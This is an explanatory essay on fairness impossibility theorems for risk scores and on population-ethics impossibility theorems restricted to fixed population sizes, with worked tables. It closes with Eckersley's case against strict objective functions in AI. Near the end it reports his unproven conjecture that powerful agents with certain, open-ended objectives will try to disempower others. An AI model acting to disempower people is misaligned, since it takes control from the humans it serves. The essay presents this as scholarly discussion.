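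Changing the threshold for a high-risk label does not by itself equalise error rates between groups with different base rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a calibrated score for 20,000 people in two groups of equal size, with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap in error rates remains at every threshold. Using a different threshold for each group can equalise the error rates, but precision then differs between the groups. The same work suggests choosing the criterion according to the use. Equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, but false positives may matter more in detention, where they are people held without cause. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs calibrated scores.

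### Requiring different things of scores and decisions

Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar found another way to reconcile the criteria, which *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) summarises. They require calibration of the scores but equal error rates only of the decisions based on them. Suppose that a tool uses only two scores in each group:

| | Base rate | Share with high score | High score | Low score |
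|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Group 2 | 30% | 32% | 0.56 | 0.18 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups. If the tool flags everyone who scores above 0.5, it flags 60% of the people with the outcome and 20% of the people without it in each group, so the error rates are equal. This does not contradict either theorem, because the average scores are not balanced and precision is 75% in the first group and 56% in the second.

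The example also shows how equal error rates shrink the difference between groups. The base rates differ by 20 points, but the shares whom the tool flags differ by only 8. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proves that, with equal error rates, the difference in flags is always the difference in base rates multiplied by

(1 − miss rate) − false positive rate,

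which here is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The multiplier is below 1 for any imperfect tool and above 0 for any tool that is better than chance. A designer who chooses equal error rates therefore also chooses predictions that understate the recorded difference between groups. Some people would welcome that and others would object to it.

Equal base rates also remove this conflict. A tool with equal error rates then flags the same share of each group, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) confirms that the two criteria are compatible in this case. Precision can be equal too. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows the connection by noting that precision times the share flagged equals the base rate times (1 − miss rate), since both give the share of a group that has the outcome and is flagged.

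### Equal base rates are not sufficient

Equal base rates allow the criteria to agree but don't guarantee it. Suppose that half of each of two groups has the outcome. A tool gives everyone in the first group a score of 0.5. In the second group, it gives half the people 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but they are not balanced:

| | Average score with the outcome | Average score without it |
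|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second group | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The figure is 0.82 because 90% of the people in the second group who have the outcome score 0.9 and the other 10% score 0.1. The tool's scores are much more informative about the second group than the first. This benefits people in the second group who don't have the outcome, since their average score is far lower than that of people without the outcome in the first group.

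Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when base rates are equal, a designer can always satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score. If the data don't distinguish between members of the first group, this is the only way to do so, because any informative calibrated score for the second group would violate the balance conditions. The designer would then have to discard everything known about the second group, so collecting better data on the first group would be more useful.

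Single-peakedness guarantees that majority rule gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd. Equal base rates are a weaker restriction in this respect, because the designer still has to look for a scoring rule that satisfies the fairness conditions, and the best one available may be of little use.

### Groups with nearly equal base rates

Few groups have exactly equal base rates, so the approximate case matters. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if calibration and balance hold approximately, then either the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. As the violations allowed in the fairness conditions shrink to zero, so does the possible deviation from one of these two cases.

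The equation for calibrated scores gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose that a designer accepts differences of up to five percentage points in x and in y. The higher the average score for people with the outcome, the better the tool identifies them, and some gaps in base rates require it to identify them very well:

| Base rates of the two groups | Lowest acceptable average score for people with the outcome, first group |
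|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 50% |
| 50% and 40% | 75% |
| 51% and 39% (COMPAS data) | 80% |
| 50% and 30% | 88% |

In the first row, even a useless score qualifies, because giving everyone their group's base rate produces differences of exactly five points. When the gap is ten points, the tool has to be fairly accurate to qualify.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, express the relationship exactly. They assume that scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They then measure how far the scores depart from calibration within groups and from balance, weighting each departure by how many people it affects and how well both groups are represented among them. These weighted departures add up to

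mean squared error × (first group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it).

Elzayn and Goldin call this product the total unfairness budget. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 50% and 30%, the first group makes up 62.5% of the people with the outcome and 41.7% of those without it, so the second factor is 0.21. With base rates of 50% and 48%, it falls to 0.02, which makes the budget about a tenth as large at the same accuracy. Nearly equal base rates therefore bring most of the benefit of equal ones.

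The budget is a net figure, however, so it can be zero even when scores depart far from balance in opposite directions. In the earlier example with equal base rates, people with the outcome score 0.32 higher in the second group than in the first, and people without it score 0.32 lower. These differences cancel, so the budget is zero.

In tests on the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that adding features made predictions more accurate and reduced total unfairness, as the identity implies. Common methods for improving fairness tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another, and they increased the total when they also reduced accuracy. A designer who cannot change the base rates can still reduce the total by making predictions more accurate.

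### How often approximate fairness is possible

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the theorem matters less in practice than its reputation suggests, because practitioners seldom need exact equality. They counted the combinations of precision, miss rate and false positive rate, in whole percentages, that satisfy Chouldechova's formula for two groups. Over all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with exact equality to 199,314 when each of these three measures could differ between the groups by up to ten percentage points. With a five-point tolerance, they found many combinations when the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart.

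This count does not show that anyone could build the corresponding tools, since the available features may not allow the required precision. A fixed tolerance can also allow large relative differences when rates are low. Bell and colleagues note that false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% would pass a five-point test, although one is 20 times the other.

For their experiments, they therefore required each group's rates to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. They used five datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, results from two Portuguese schools, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and a large US household survey. These gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups. For each combination, an optimisation program looked for a set of people to flag that met all three fairness conditions and in which 70% had the outcome.

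The program found a suitable set of at least one size in 29 of the 32 cases. In 15 of these it succeeded for every size, and in the other 14 only for some, such as sets of between 5% and 20% of the people. It found no suitable set for results in Ukrainian by sex, results in German by urban or rural residence, or loan defaults by education.

The level of the base rates mattered as well as the gap between them. For German results, the base rates were 27% and 9%, and no set met the conditions. For travel time by race in the US survey, the base rates ranged from 49% to 69%, a slightly larger gap, yet sets containing up to 55% of the people met the conditions. A possible reason is that Chouldechova's formula depends on the odds, which differ by a factor of 3.9 in the German case but only 2.4 in the US case.

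These experiments were easier than real prediction because the program knew who had the outcome and could choose people accordingly, whereas a real tool has to work from features. Bell and colleagues argue that if a suitable set exists, so does a function that selects it, for example by listing its members. But a function that only lists members could not be applied to new people. The experiments show that approximate fairness is arithmetically possible, but the paper leaves open how to find a model that achieves it.

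The tolerance also allows large differences in who gets flagged. Suppose a tool flags 2% of the people with the outcome in one group and 15% in another. The miss rates of 98% and 85% are within the permitted ratio, but a person with the outcome in the second group is more than seven times as likely to be flagged. This is a serious inequality if the flag leads to tutoring or medical care. The tolerance may explain why the program found suitable sets in the diabetes data, where 90% of women and 45% of men had the outcome, as long as it selected only 5% to 10% of the people.

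A similar choice of measure would make COMPAS look fair. With the base rates in its data and a miss rate of 40% for both groups, a precision of 70% for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants would give false positive rates of 27% and 26%. The ratios between the groups for miss rate, precision and false positive rate are all within the tolerance. But 30% of flags for Black defendants and 40% of flags for white defendants would be wrong, and the ratio of 1.33 is outside the tolerance.

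Elzayn and Goldin's identity supports Bell and colleagues' general conclusion that more accurate prediction makes approximate fairness easier to achieve. It also confirms that relaxing the conditions means dividing up a fixed amount of unfairness, so the tolerances should depend on which errors do the most harm.

### Measured base rates

The available data contain both small gaps and large ones. These figures come from Chouldechova and from Bell and colleagues:

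| Outcome | Groups | Base rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending within two years, Broward County | Black and white defendants | 51% and 39% |
| Loan default, Taiwan | Men and women | 24% and 21% |
| Loan default, Taiwan | Three levels of education | 11% to 25% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Women and men | 90% and 45% |
| Public health coverage, United States | Four racial groups | 35% to 52% |
| Higher income, United States | Four racial groups | 25% to 45% |

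None of the 32 comparisons in Bell and colleagues' data has exactly equal base rates. The smallest gap is 0.3 points, between boys and girls in Ukrainian mathematics results. The gap is below five points in 15 comparisons and above ten points in eight. It also depends heavily on how the groups are defined: it is below five points in 12 of the 16 comparisons by sex, but in none of the five by race.

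Dividing people into smaller groups can widen the largest gap in base rates and never narrows it. In the US income data, the gap is 11 points by sex, 20 by race, and 30 by both together, from 22% for women in the "other" racial category to 52% for white men. Bell and colleagues show that this follows from how averages work. The base rate for all white people lies between those for white men and white women, so splitting a group always produces a subgroup at least as far from the others. A tool can therefore meet the restriction for men and women and for each racial group, but fail it for Black women.

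A base rate also depends on who is included in the data. The diabetes records describe 520 people who answered a questionnaire from a diabetes hospital, and 62% of them had the outcome. We can infer little about Bangladeshi women in general from the 90% rate among women in these records. If a clinic used a tool built on the records to screen the public, the base rates would be very different.

Platforms rarely publish base rates for content moderation by user group. The outcome is also harder to define, because whether a post breaks a rule is a judgement. Rewording a rule could create or remove a gap in base rates between two dialects even if what people write stays the same.

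### Recorded labels and true outcomes

Base rates come from records, which may not match what happened. In criminal justice, researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests, so people who reoffend without being caught count as not reoffending. McNamara also points out that authorities can distort apparent reoffending trends by targeting particular populations because of earlier risk assessments.

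Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police record 90% of the reoffenders in the first group and 70% in the second. The recorded base rates are then 45% and 35%, so the fairness criteria conflict when measured on the records. They could agree if measured on actual behaviour, but nobody has the data to check.

A score calibrated to these records will underestimate risk in the second group by 15 points on average. The measured error rates are wrong too. In the second group, 65% of people have no recorded offence, but nearly a quarter of them did reoffend, so some of the tool's apparent false positives may be correct. In the first group, only 9% of people with no recorded offence reoffended.

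Recording errors can also make different base rates look equal. If 50% of one group and 40% of another reoffend, and the police record 80% of reoffenders in the first and all of them in the second, the records show 40% for both, so the data satisfy the restriction even though the groups do not. Equal recorded rates are good evidence of equal true rates only if recording errors are similar across groups. Testing whether they are requires an independent measure, such as a survey or a follow-up of people outside the usual records.

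### Resampling and matching

A developer can make base rates equal in a dataset by leaving some people out. Suppose a tool has a miss rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 40% in each of two groups, whose base rates are 50% and 30%. If the developer randomly drops people without the outcome from the second group until its base rate is 50%, the error rates stay the same, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Precision is now 60% in both groups, so the tool seems to satisfy every criterion. In the real second group, however, its precision is 39%.

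Training on such data can also distort the scores. If the model can tell which group a person belongs to, it will learn the artificial base rate. A member of the second group with a true risk of 30% will then get a score of about 50%, and one with a true risk of 50% will get about 70%. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a case in which Sariola and colleagues (2026) resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. The groups then appeared to be at parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

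Matching is more selective. It compares people from different groups who are alike in relevant respects, and the philosopher Fabian Beigang has proposed it as a way to reconcile the fairness criteria. Suppose that reoffending depends only on whether someone has a criminal record: 60% of those with a record reoffend, and 20% of those without one. In group 1, 600 of 1,000 people have a record, and in group 2 only 200 do. The tool flags everyone with a record:

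| | Base rate | Precision | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, everyone | 44% | 60% | 43% | 18% |
| Group 2, everyone | 28% | 60% | 11% | 57% |
| Either group, after matching | 33% | 60% | 20% | 40% |

Pairing people with the same record leaves 600 from each group, 200 with a record and 400 without. All the criteria agree on this sample, but the tool and the people have not changed. The tool still flags 43% of all the people in group 1 who will not reoffend.

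Matching people by record shows that the tool treats those with the same record the same way regardless of group, which addresses the concern about direct discrimination. The full comparison shows how much the tool's mistakes harm each group. Which comparison matters more depends partly on whether the record is a fair basis for comparison. If the police stop members of group 1 more often, some of the difference in records comes from policing, and matching on records hides that difference.

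It may also be possible to change the base rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* recommends addressing their social causes. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models people whose decision to comply with a rule depends partly on how a classifier will treat them. It proves that a classifier can then achieve both predictive parity and equal error rates, even if the groups face different costs. Chouldechova's formula still holds there, so unless the classifier makes no false positives, this can work only if people's responses equalize the groups' base rates. Whether real people would respond this way is an empirical question.

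### Models with many groups, tasks and places

A general-purpose AI model might be used in many countries to screen job applications, flag insurance claims and sort medical queries. Each use has its own outcome and base rates. With five groups, 20 tasks and ten countries, equal base rates would require 800 separate equalities, four for each task in each country.

Slightly under half of the comparisons in Bell and colleagues' data had base-rate gaps below five points. If ten tasks were drawn independently from a similar collection, all ten would have gaps that small only about once in 2,000 tries. This figure is only illustrative, because real tasks are not independent and the datasets were not chosen to represent the uses of AI. Still, a developer would need a specific reason to expect equal base rates across so many uses.

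Base rates have to be equal in the whole population that a fairness claim covers, and equal rates within each place do not guarantee this. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 60% in one city and 20% in another. If three-quarters of the first group and one-quarter of the second live in the first city, the overall base rates are 50% and 30%. A tool could meet every criterion in each city and still have unequal error rates when the developer pools the results. Two groups can also have equal overall base rates but opposite gaps in the two cities.

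A further difficulty is that a general-purpose model uses the same internal features for many tasks. A developer might want these features to reveal nothing about group membership, either in the population as a whole or among people with the same outcome. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that if base rates differ, such features cannot help to predict the outcome at all. To see why, take any feature, and let P₁ be the share of people with the outcome who have it and P₀ the share of people without the outcome who have it. By assumption, these shares are the same in both groups, so the feature occurs in a group with base rate b at a rate of

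b·P₁ + (1 − b)·P₀.

For this to be the same at two different base rates, P₁ must equal P₀, so the feature must be equally common with and without the outcome. Equal base rates remove the problem for one task, but the next task that uses the same features may have unequal base rates. The paper also cites a result by Lechner and colleagues (2021) that no set of features can be fair for every later task.

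Much of what a general-purpose model does, such as drafting a letter, involves no prediction about a person, so there are no base rates to compare and these theorems don't apply. Other tasks predict a quantity, such as income or length of hospital stay, and the conflict is less strict for them. In an example from Elzayn and Goldin, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether each person's outcome is above one half. It predicts 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. One group makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome.

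The groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3, and the predictions are imperfect. But people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same prediction. The example depends on predictions that jump at one half. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if a group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and average predictions never change faster than the outcomes. If a developer turns the prediction into a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether income exceeds a threshold, the original theorem applies again and the groups' base rates above that threshold have to be equal.

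## Fixed populations in population ethics

Population ethics ranks outcomes that may contain different people or different numbers of people. Its impossibility theorems concern orderings of all possible populations, and this section considers restricting them to populations with a fixed number of people. In *Postscript*, Derek Parfit (2004) expressed a hope of "quarantining" the impossibility to choices that affect how many people exist. He compared the problem to the difficulty ethical theories have with infinite amounts of happiness, which doesn't undermine our confidence in those theories when the amounts are finite.

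### Parfit's three kinds of choice

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, classifies choices by two questions: whether the same people would exist in both outcomes and, if not, whether the same number would. He illustrates the answers with three imagined women:

| Kind of choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Same people | Ruth is pregnant. If she takes a painless treatment, her child will live to 80 instead of 40. |
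| Same number, different people | If Clare conceives now, her child will live to 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. |
| Different numbers | Any child Sarah has will live to 40. She can have a child or have none. |

A restriction to fixed populations includes Ruth's and Clare's choices but excludes Sarah's, which is a different-number choice, the kind Parfit considers hardest. Judging her choice requires deciding whether an extra life worth living makes an outcome better, and people disagree about that even when they agree about Ruth's choice.

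### Where the main views agree

Let n be the number of people who ever live and w their average lifetime welfare, where a life with welfare 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Greaves's *Population axiology* gives the formulas for the main views. The total view values an outcome at n × w, and the average view values it at w. A critical-level view values it at n × (w − α), where α is the welfare that an extra life must exceed to make the outcome better.

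If n is the same in every outcome, all three values rise when w rises and depend on nothing else that varies. The three views therefore rank the outcomes identically. They come apart when n varies:

| | 100 people at 10 | 100 people at 9 | 10,000 people at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Average | 10 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Critical level of 1 | 900 | 800 | −8,000 |

The first outcome beats the second on every view. The large population ranks first on the total view and last on the other two. It would also rank first on a critical-level view with α below about 0.1.

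Each view has an unwelcome implication that appears only when population size varies. The total view implies that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view implies that adding a person who suffers can be better than adding people with good lives. If one person has a welfare of 100, adding two people at 1 lowers the average to 34, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 49.5. Critical-level views have the same defect. With a critical level of 2, adding three people at 1 subtracts 3 from the value of the outcome, while adding one person at −0.5 subtracts only 2.5.

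Greaves points out that a view about fixed populations is compatible with many views about varying populations. Someone could agree with us about every choice like Ruth's or Clare's and still disagree about Sarah's.

The agreement at fixed size also depends on the views counting everyone's welfare equally. Theodore Sider's formula, which he did not offer as a serious proposal, gives the best-off person full weight and each person further down less weight. Suppose each person with positive welfare has half the weight of the next person up. If Jim has 100 and Bob has 20, the value is 100 + 10 = 110. If both have 60, the total welfare is the same, but the value is only 60 + 30 = 90. Views can therefore still disagree about distribution when the population's size is fixed.

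### One of Arrhenius's theorems

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six impossibility theorems in this field. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives shorter proofs, and the second theorem takes only three steps. Welfare levels are whole numbers. Levels 1 to 3 are lives barely worth living, and we can let 100 stand for an excellent life. The theorem says that no transitive ranking of all populations meets these four conditions:

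| Condition | What it requires | Sizes it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If everyone in each of two equally large populations has the same welfare, the population with the higher level is better. | Equal |
| Inequality Aversion | Take any number of people at a high level and any two lower levels. If there are enough people at the lowest level, it is at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level. | Equal |
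| Dominance Addition | Raising everyone's welfare and also adding people with lives worth living produces an outcome at least as good. | Different |
| Quality | Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large. | Mostly different |

Suppose that ten people at 100 are a population of the kind that Quality describes, and that 990 worse-off people are enough for Inequality Aversion. The proof then compares four outcomes:

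| Outcome | People and welfare | Why it is at least as good as the outcome above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 at 100 | |
| 2 | 10 at 101 and 990 at 1 | Dominance Addition |
| 3 | 1,000 at 2 | Inequality Aversion |
| 4 | 1,000 at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance (strictly better) |

By transitivity, outcome 4 is better than outcome 1. This contradicts Quality, which requires outcome 1 to be at least as good as outcome 4. On the total view, 990 is the smallest number that works, and it gives outcomes 2 and 3 the same total of 2,000. The number may be different on other views, but the condition guarantees that some number is enough.

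The population grows only in the first step. If every outcome must contain the same number of people, whether ten or 1,000, no step can lead from outcome 1 to outcome 2. Dominance Addition then never applies, because it always involves adding at least one person. Quality still applies in a few cases, but there it only requires that excellent lives be at least as good as the same number of poor ones.

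The four conditions are compatible when population size is fixed, because the total view satisfies all of them, and by the earlier argument so do the average and critical-level views. Showing this takes an example, since another proof of incompatibility could exist even if one fails. When size varies, the total view violates Quality, and the average view violates Dominance Addition because the average falls from 100 in outcome 1 to 2 in outcome 2.

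The same restriction resolves a more complicated theorem. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, has six requirements, and three of them compare populations of equal size:

- A population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other.
- Perfect equality is never worse than an unequal distribution with a lower average among the same number of people.
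- Some number of excellent lives is enough to compensate for one life slightly below zero, when the alternative is that everyone has a life barely worth living.

The other three are avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, never preferring to add bad lives instead of good ones, and a principle about adding people. Under that principle, if adding some worse-off people is bad, adding a larger number of even worse-off people is at least as bad. When the number of people is fixed, this principle never applies, and the total view satisfies the other five.

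### A cap on size

Arrhenius compares his domain, all logically possible populations, to the unrestricted domain in Arrow's theorem. He mentions that we could narrow his own domain to populations that the laws of nature allow. *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion* (Cowen, 2001) proposes a related restriction, which lets population size vary up to some very large maximum. Cowen's earlier impossibility theorem, in *What do we learn from the repugnant conclusion?* (1996), includes universal domain among its axioms.

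Cowen gives three reasons for the cap. First, arguments that rely on an unlimited supply of people resemble Pascal's wager, where a large enough reward in heaven outweighs any doubt about God, and most philosophers distrust that kind of reasoning. Second, without a maximum there may be no best outcome, just as there is no largest number. Third, the universe appears to contain a finite amount of matter and energy. He does not claim these reasons are conclusive.

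Capping population size only partly prevents the total view from ranking large populations with low welfare above smaller, excellent ones. With a maximum of 333 people, no permitted population at level 3 has a higher total than ten people at level 100, so the total view satisfies Quality. But 101 people at level 3 still have a higher total than three people at level 100. An excellent population avoids being outranked in this way only if it is large enough relative to the cap.

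### Same number, different people

Two outcomes can contain the same number of people but different people. Suppose that if Clare conceives now, her child will die at 40, and if she waits, she will have a different child who will live longer. Conceiving now is not worse for the first child, whose life is well worth living and who would otherwise never exist. Most people still think that Clare should wait. Their judgement conflicts with the principle that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one, a conflict known as the non-identity problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, it arises because any particular person's existence is so precarious that almost any choice about the future changes who will live.

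The problem can affect whole populations. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, an early discussion, describes a technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later. We can assume that the same people would have been born either way, so the technician's laziness is worse for the people the leak kills. But a national energy policy changes how people live, whom they meet and when they conceive. If a cheap policy causes deadly floods in later centuries, the victims would not have existed under the more expensive policy, so the choice is not worse for any of them.

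Arrhenius's Egalitarian Dominance condition applies to any two equally large populations, whoever is in them. If longer lives have higher welfare, it implies that the outcome is better if Clare waits. Someone who counts only harm to particular people would therefore reject this condition, even though population size is fixed.

Parfit argues for the No Difference View, on which it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is worse for anyone in particular. On Two-Tier Views, it makes some difference, and we have weaker reasons to avoid bad effects that are worse for no one in particular. David Boonin accepts that Clare's choice would make things worse but denies that it would be wrong. He compares it to keeping a small sum of money that could have saved a distant child, which many people think is not wrong. Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things much worse when an alternative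 would harm no one and have no other moral flaw.

Another reply keeps the focus on harm but measures it differently. For each person in an outcome, we take the gap between their welfare there and the highest welfare they would have in any available outcome, then add up the gaps. If the same people exist in every outcome, the sum of their highest levels is a constant, so

total harm = constant − total welfare.

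With a fixed population, minimising harm is the same as maximising total welfare, and the dispute disappears. In Clare's case, each possible child exists in only one outcome, so neither outcome involves harm and the two count as equally good. Meacham avoids this result in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* by matching people across outcomes. If the later child is the counterpart of the earlier one, conceiving now involves harm.

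Considering only choices that leave the same people existing would therefore remove this conflict too, but few long-term choices do. Parfit argues that small changes in who meets whom spread through later generations, until the people who exist under one choice are quite different from those who would exist under another.

Ralf Bader makes the restriction to a fixed population size part of his moral theory. He holds that populations of different sizes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Greaves objects that if adding one person turned everyone else's life from bliss into misery, the result would clearly be worse. *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel 2015) also argues that a difference in numbers alone does not make two populations incomparable.

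### Many small benefits against a few large ones

Some conflicts remain even when the same people exist in every outcome. One concerns whether small benefits to many people can outweigh a large loss to one, as Inequality Aversion implies. In the step from outcome 2 to outcome 3, ten people fall from 101 to 2 so that 990 others can rise from 1 to 2. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to reject Inequality Aversion, and that reason doesn't depend on population size.

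Rejecting it is costly, because Thomas derives a version of it from a more modest condition, which Arrhenius calls General Non-Elitism. This says that when one person falls by a single level, raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level makes up for it. Suppose that one worse-off person is always enough, and consider the same eight people in four outcomes:

| Outcome | Welfare of the eight people |
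|---|---|
| W | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| X | 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Y | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Z | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

At each step, everyone above the lowest level falls by one level, and an equal number of people rise from level 1 to join them. Each outcome is therefore at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity Z is at least as good as W. Between W and Z, the first person loses three levels and seven others gain one each. With more levels and more people, similar steps take someone from an excellent life to one barely worth living. This contradicts the view that no number of tiny gains can justify such a loss.

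One reply is to accept the result, as proponents of the total view do. Another is to deny that the steps are as harmless as they look. Thomas notes that General Non-Elitism is plausible only if neighbouring welfare levels are close together. If a step crosses an important boundary, such as the loss of everything that makes a life excellent, perhaps no number of small gains can make up for it. A cap on population size can also block the argument, because the number of people it requires may double at every step.

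The opposite policy, giving absolute priority to the worst-off, ranks a million and one people at level 1 above a million people at 100 and one at −1. Under this ranking, it is better for a million people to lose 99 levels each so that one person can gain two. Arrhenius's third requirement about populations of equal size rules out this ranking.

These trade-offs require comparing one person's gains with another's. Arrhenius notes that without such comparisons, impossibility results like Arrow's arise for fixed populations too.

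### One long life

The same problem can arise in a population of one. Cowen (1989), in *Normative population theory*, calls this case Methuselah's Paradox, after the man who lives for 969 years in the Bible. Someone may prefer a shorter life full of intense pleasures to a very long one with more total welfare. For example, 80 years at a welfare of 10 a year add up to 800, and 10,000 years at 0.1 a year add up to 1,000. Total welfare and average welfare per year again rank the two lives in opposite orders, even though only one person exists in either case.

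Arrhenius's theorems do not address this, because they start from a single figure for each person's lifetime welfare. If the figure is the sum over years, the longer life is better for the person. If we reject the sum, we need another way to combine years, and we face the same question about years that we faced about people. Is a life improved by making every year slightly better and then adding many years that are barely worth living? Fixing the length of lives as well as their number would avoid this question but exclude most medical decisions.

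One reply is that lives differ from populations because the person who lives through the bad years also enjoys the good ones. Cowen uses the analogy in the other direction, suggesting that the best population is the one an individual would choose if they had to live every life in it, one after another. People who would choose the shorter life might then also choose the smaller population.

### Eckersley's argument about AI objectives

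*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) applies the theorems to AI. An objective function gives every outcome a score, which produces a complete ranking. Arrhenius's 2000 theorem shows that every complete ranking of populations violates at least one of the theorem's requirements. Eckersley argues that building one of these violations into a machine would be irresponsible, because people don't agree on which requirement to give up. He concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objective functions in the strict sense.

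His examples include autonomous weapons, risk assessment in criminal justice and software that allocates medical resources. Such medical software may have to trade off the length and quality of some patients' lives against the fertility of others. He adds that the theorems apply equally to measures governments already use, such as the quality-adjusted life years of Britain's National Health Service.

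He argues that learning the objective from human feedback does not solve the problem. If the learned function ranks outcomes completely, it must still violate one of the requirements, and human supervisors' pairwise judgments may themselves form a cycle. He also does not think a clever formula for combining total and average welfare would help. For example, a fixed exchange rate between the two that seems sensible for today's population would make the average almost irrelevant if the population became much larger.

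Eckersley proposes two ways to make the objective uncertain. The first is to leave some comparisons undecided. In the example from Arrhenius's second theorem, the conditions require outcome 2 to be at least as good as outcome 1, 3 at least as good as 2, 4 better than 3, and 1 at least as good as 4. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such cycle must stay undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity.

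The second way is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking breaks at least one of the four requirements in the example, so the requirements' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 100%, and at least one requirement has a 25% or greater chance of being broken. For a cycle of n comparisons, that minimum is 1/n. A system could then act only when one option is likely enough to be best, and otherwise ask a human.

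### Objections to the argument

The most direct objection is that many of these systems never compare populations of different sizes. A tool that decides which of two patients sees a doctor first usually leaves the number of people unchanged, and Arrhenius's conditions are then compatible. Eckersley anticipates a similar objection, that the stakes are too low for present systems to matter, and answers that the same tensions already affect small decisions by bureaucracies and decision-support software. His answer is convincing for fertility treatment. For most decisions about bail or appointments, the remaining tensions are about fairness and trade-offs between people, which his theorem does not cover.

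Undecided comparisons also give poor guidance. Suppose a system has not decided how outcome 1 compares with outcome 2 or with outcome 4, and may move between any two outcomes whose comparison is undecided. It can go from outcome 4 to outcome 1 and then to outcome 2. But it ranks outcome 4 above outcome 3, and outcome 3 at least as high as outcome 2, so it has made things worse by its own standard. Eckersley acknowledges that none of the system's options under uncertainty is ideal, whether it does nothing, chooses at random or asks for supervision.

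Arrhenius doubts that incomparability offers a good escape. If welfare is all that matters and we can compare it between people, he sees no obvious reason why a population with very high welfare should be incomparable with one whose lives are barely worth living. The version with probabilities avoids this objection because it allows for a correct ranking that we don't know.

Others would give up one of the theorems' conditions. Greaves points out that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and closely related conclusions avoids every theorem of this kind, and some philosophers argue that our aversion to it is a bias. Eckersley objects on grounds of authority, because a developer who builds the Repugnant Conclusion into a system has settled a contested question for everyone else.

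Eckersley also conjectures, without a proof or an experiment, that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. The paper does not measure how often deployed systems face different-number choices, or which requirements their objectives violate. An analyst could run a simple test of the latter by describing the four outcomes to a reward model many times in different words and comparing the scores to see which requirement it violates most often.

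### One reply, or decades of policy

The reward models described earlier compare responses to a single prompt. When a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, nobody can predict whether one answer will lead to more births than another. Parfit says we can justifiably ignore unpredictable effects on the number of people, so we can reasonably treat this as a fixed-population case. It is not a same-people case, because even a short delay in someone's day can change which children they later have.

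The judgement may be different for all of a model's replies together. Suppose that 100 million people use a model, and that the general attitude to family life in its replies changes each user's chance of having a child by a tenth of a percentage point. The effect on any one user is too small to notice, but the total is a difference of 100,000 children. These figures are invented, and whether any model has such an effect is an empirical question. A developer could not answer it from scores given to individual replies.

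An objective that guides policy over decades has to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) lists birth control, child allowances, genetic screening and the education of young women among the ways people now affect who will live and how many. A system that advises a government on any of these, or on housing and pensions, is making different-number choices.

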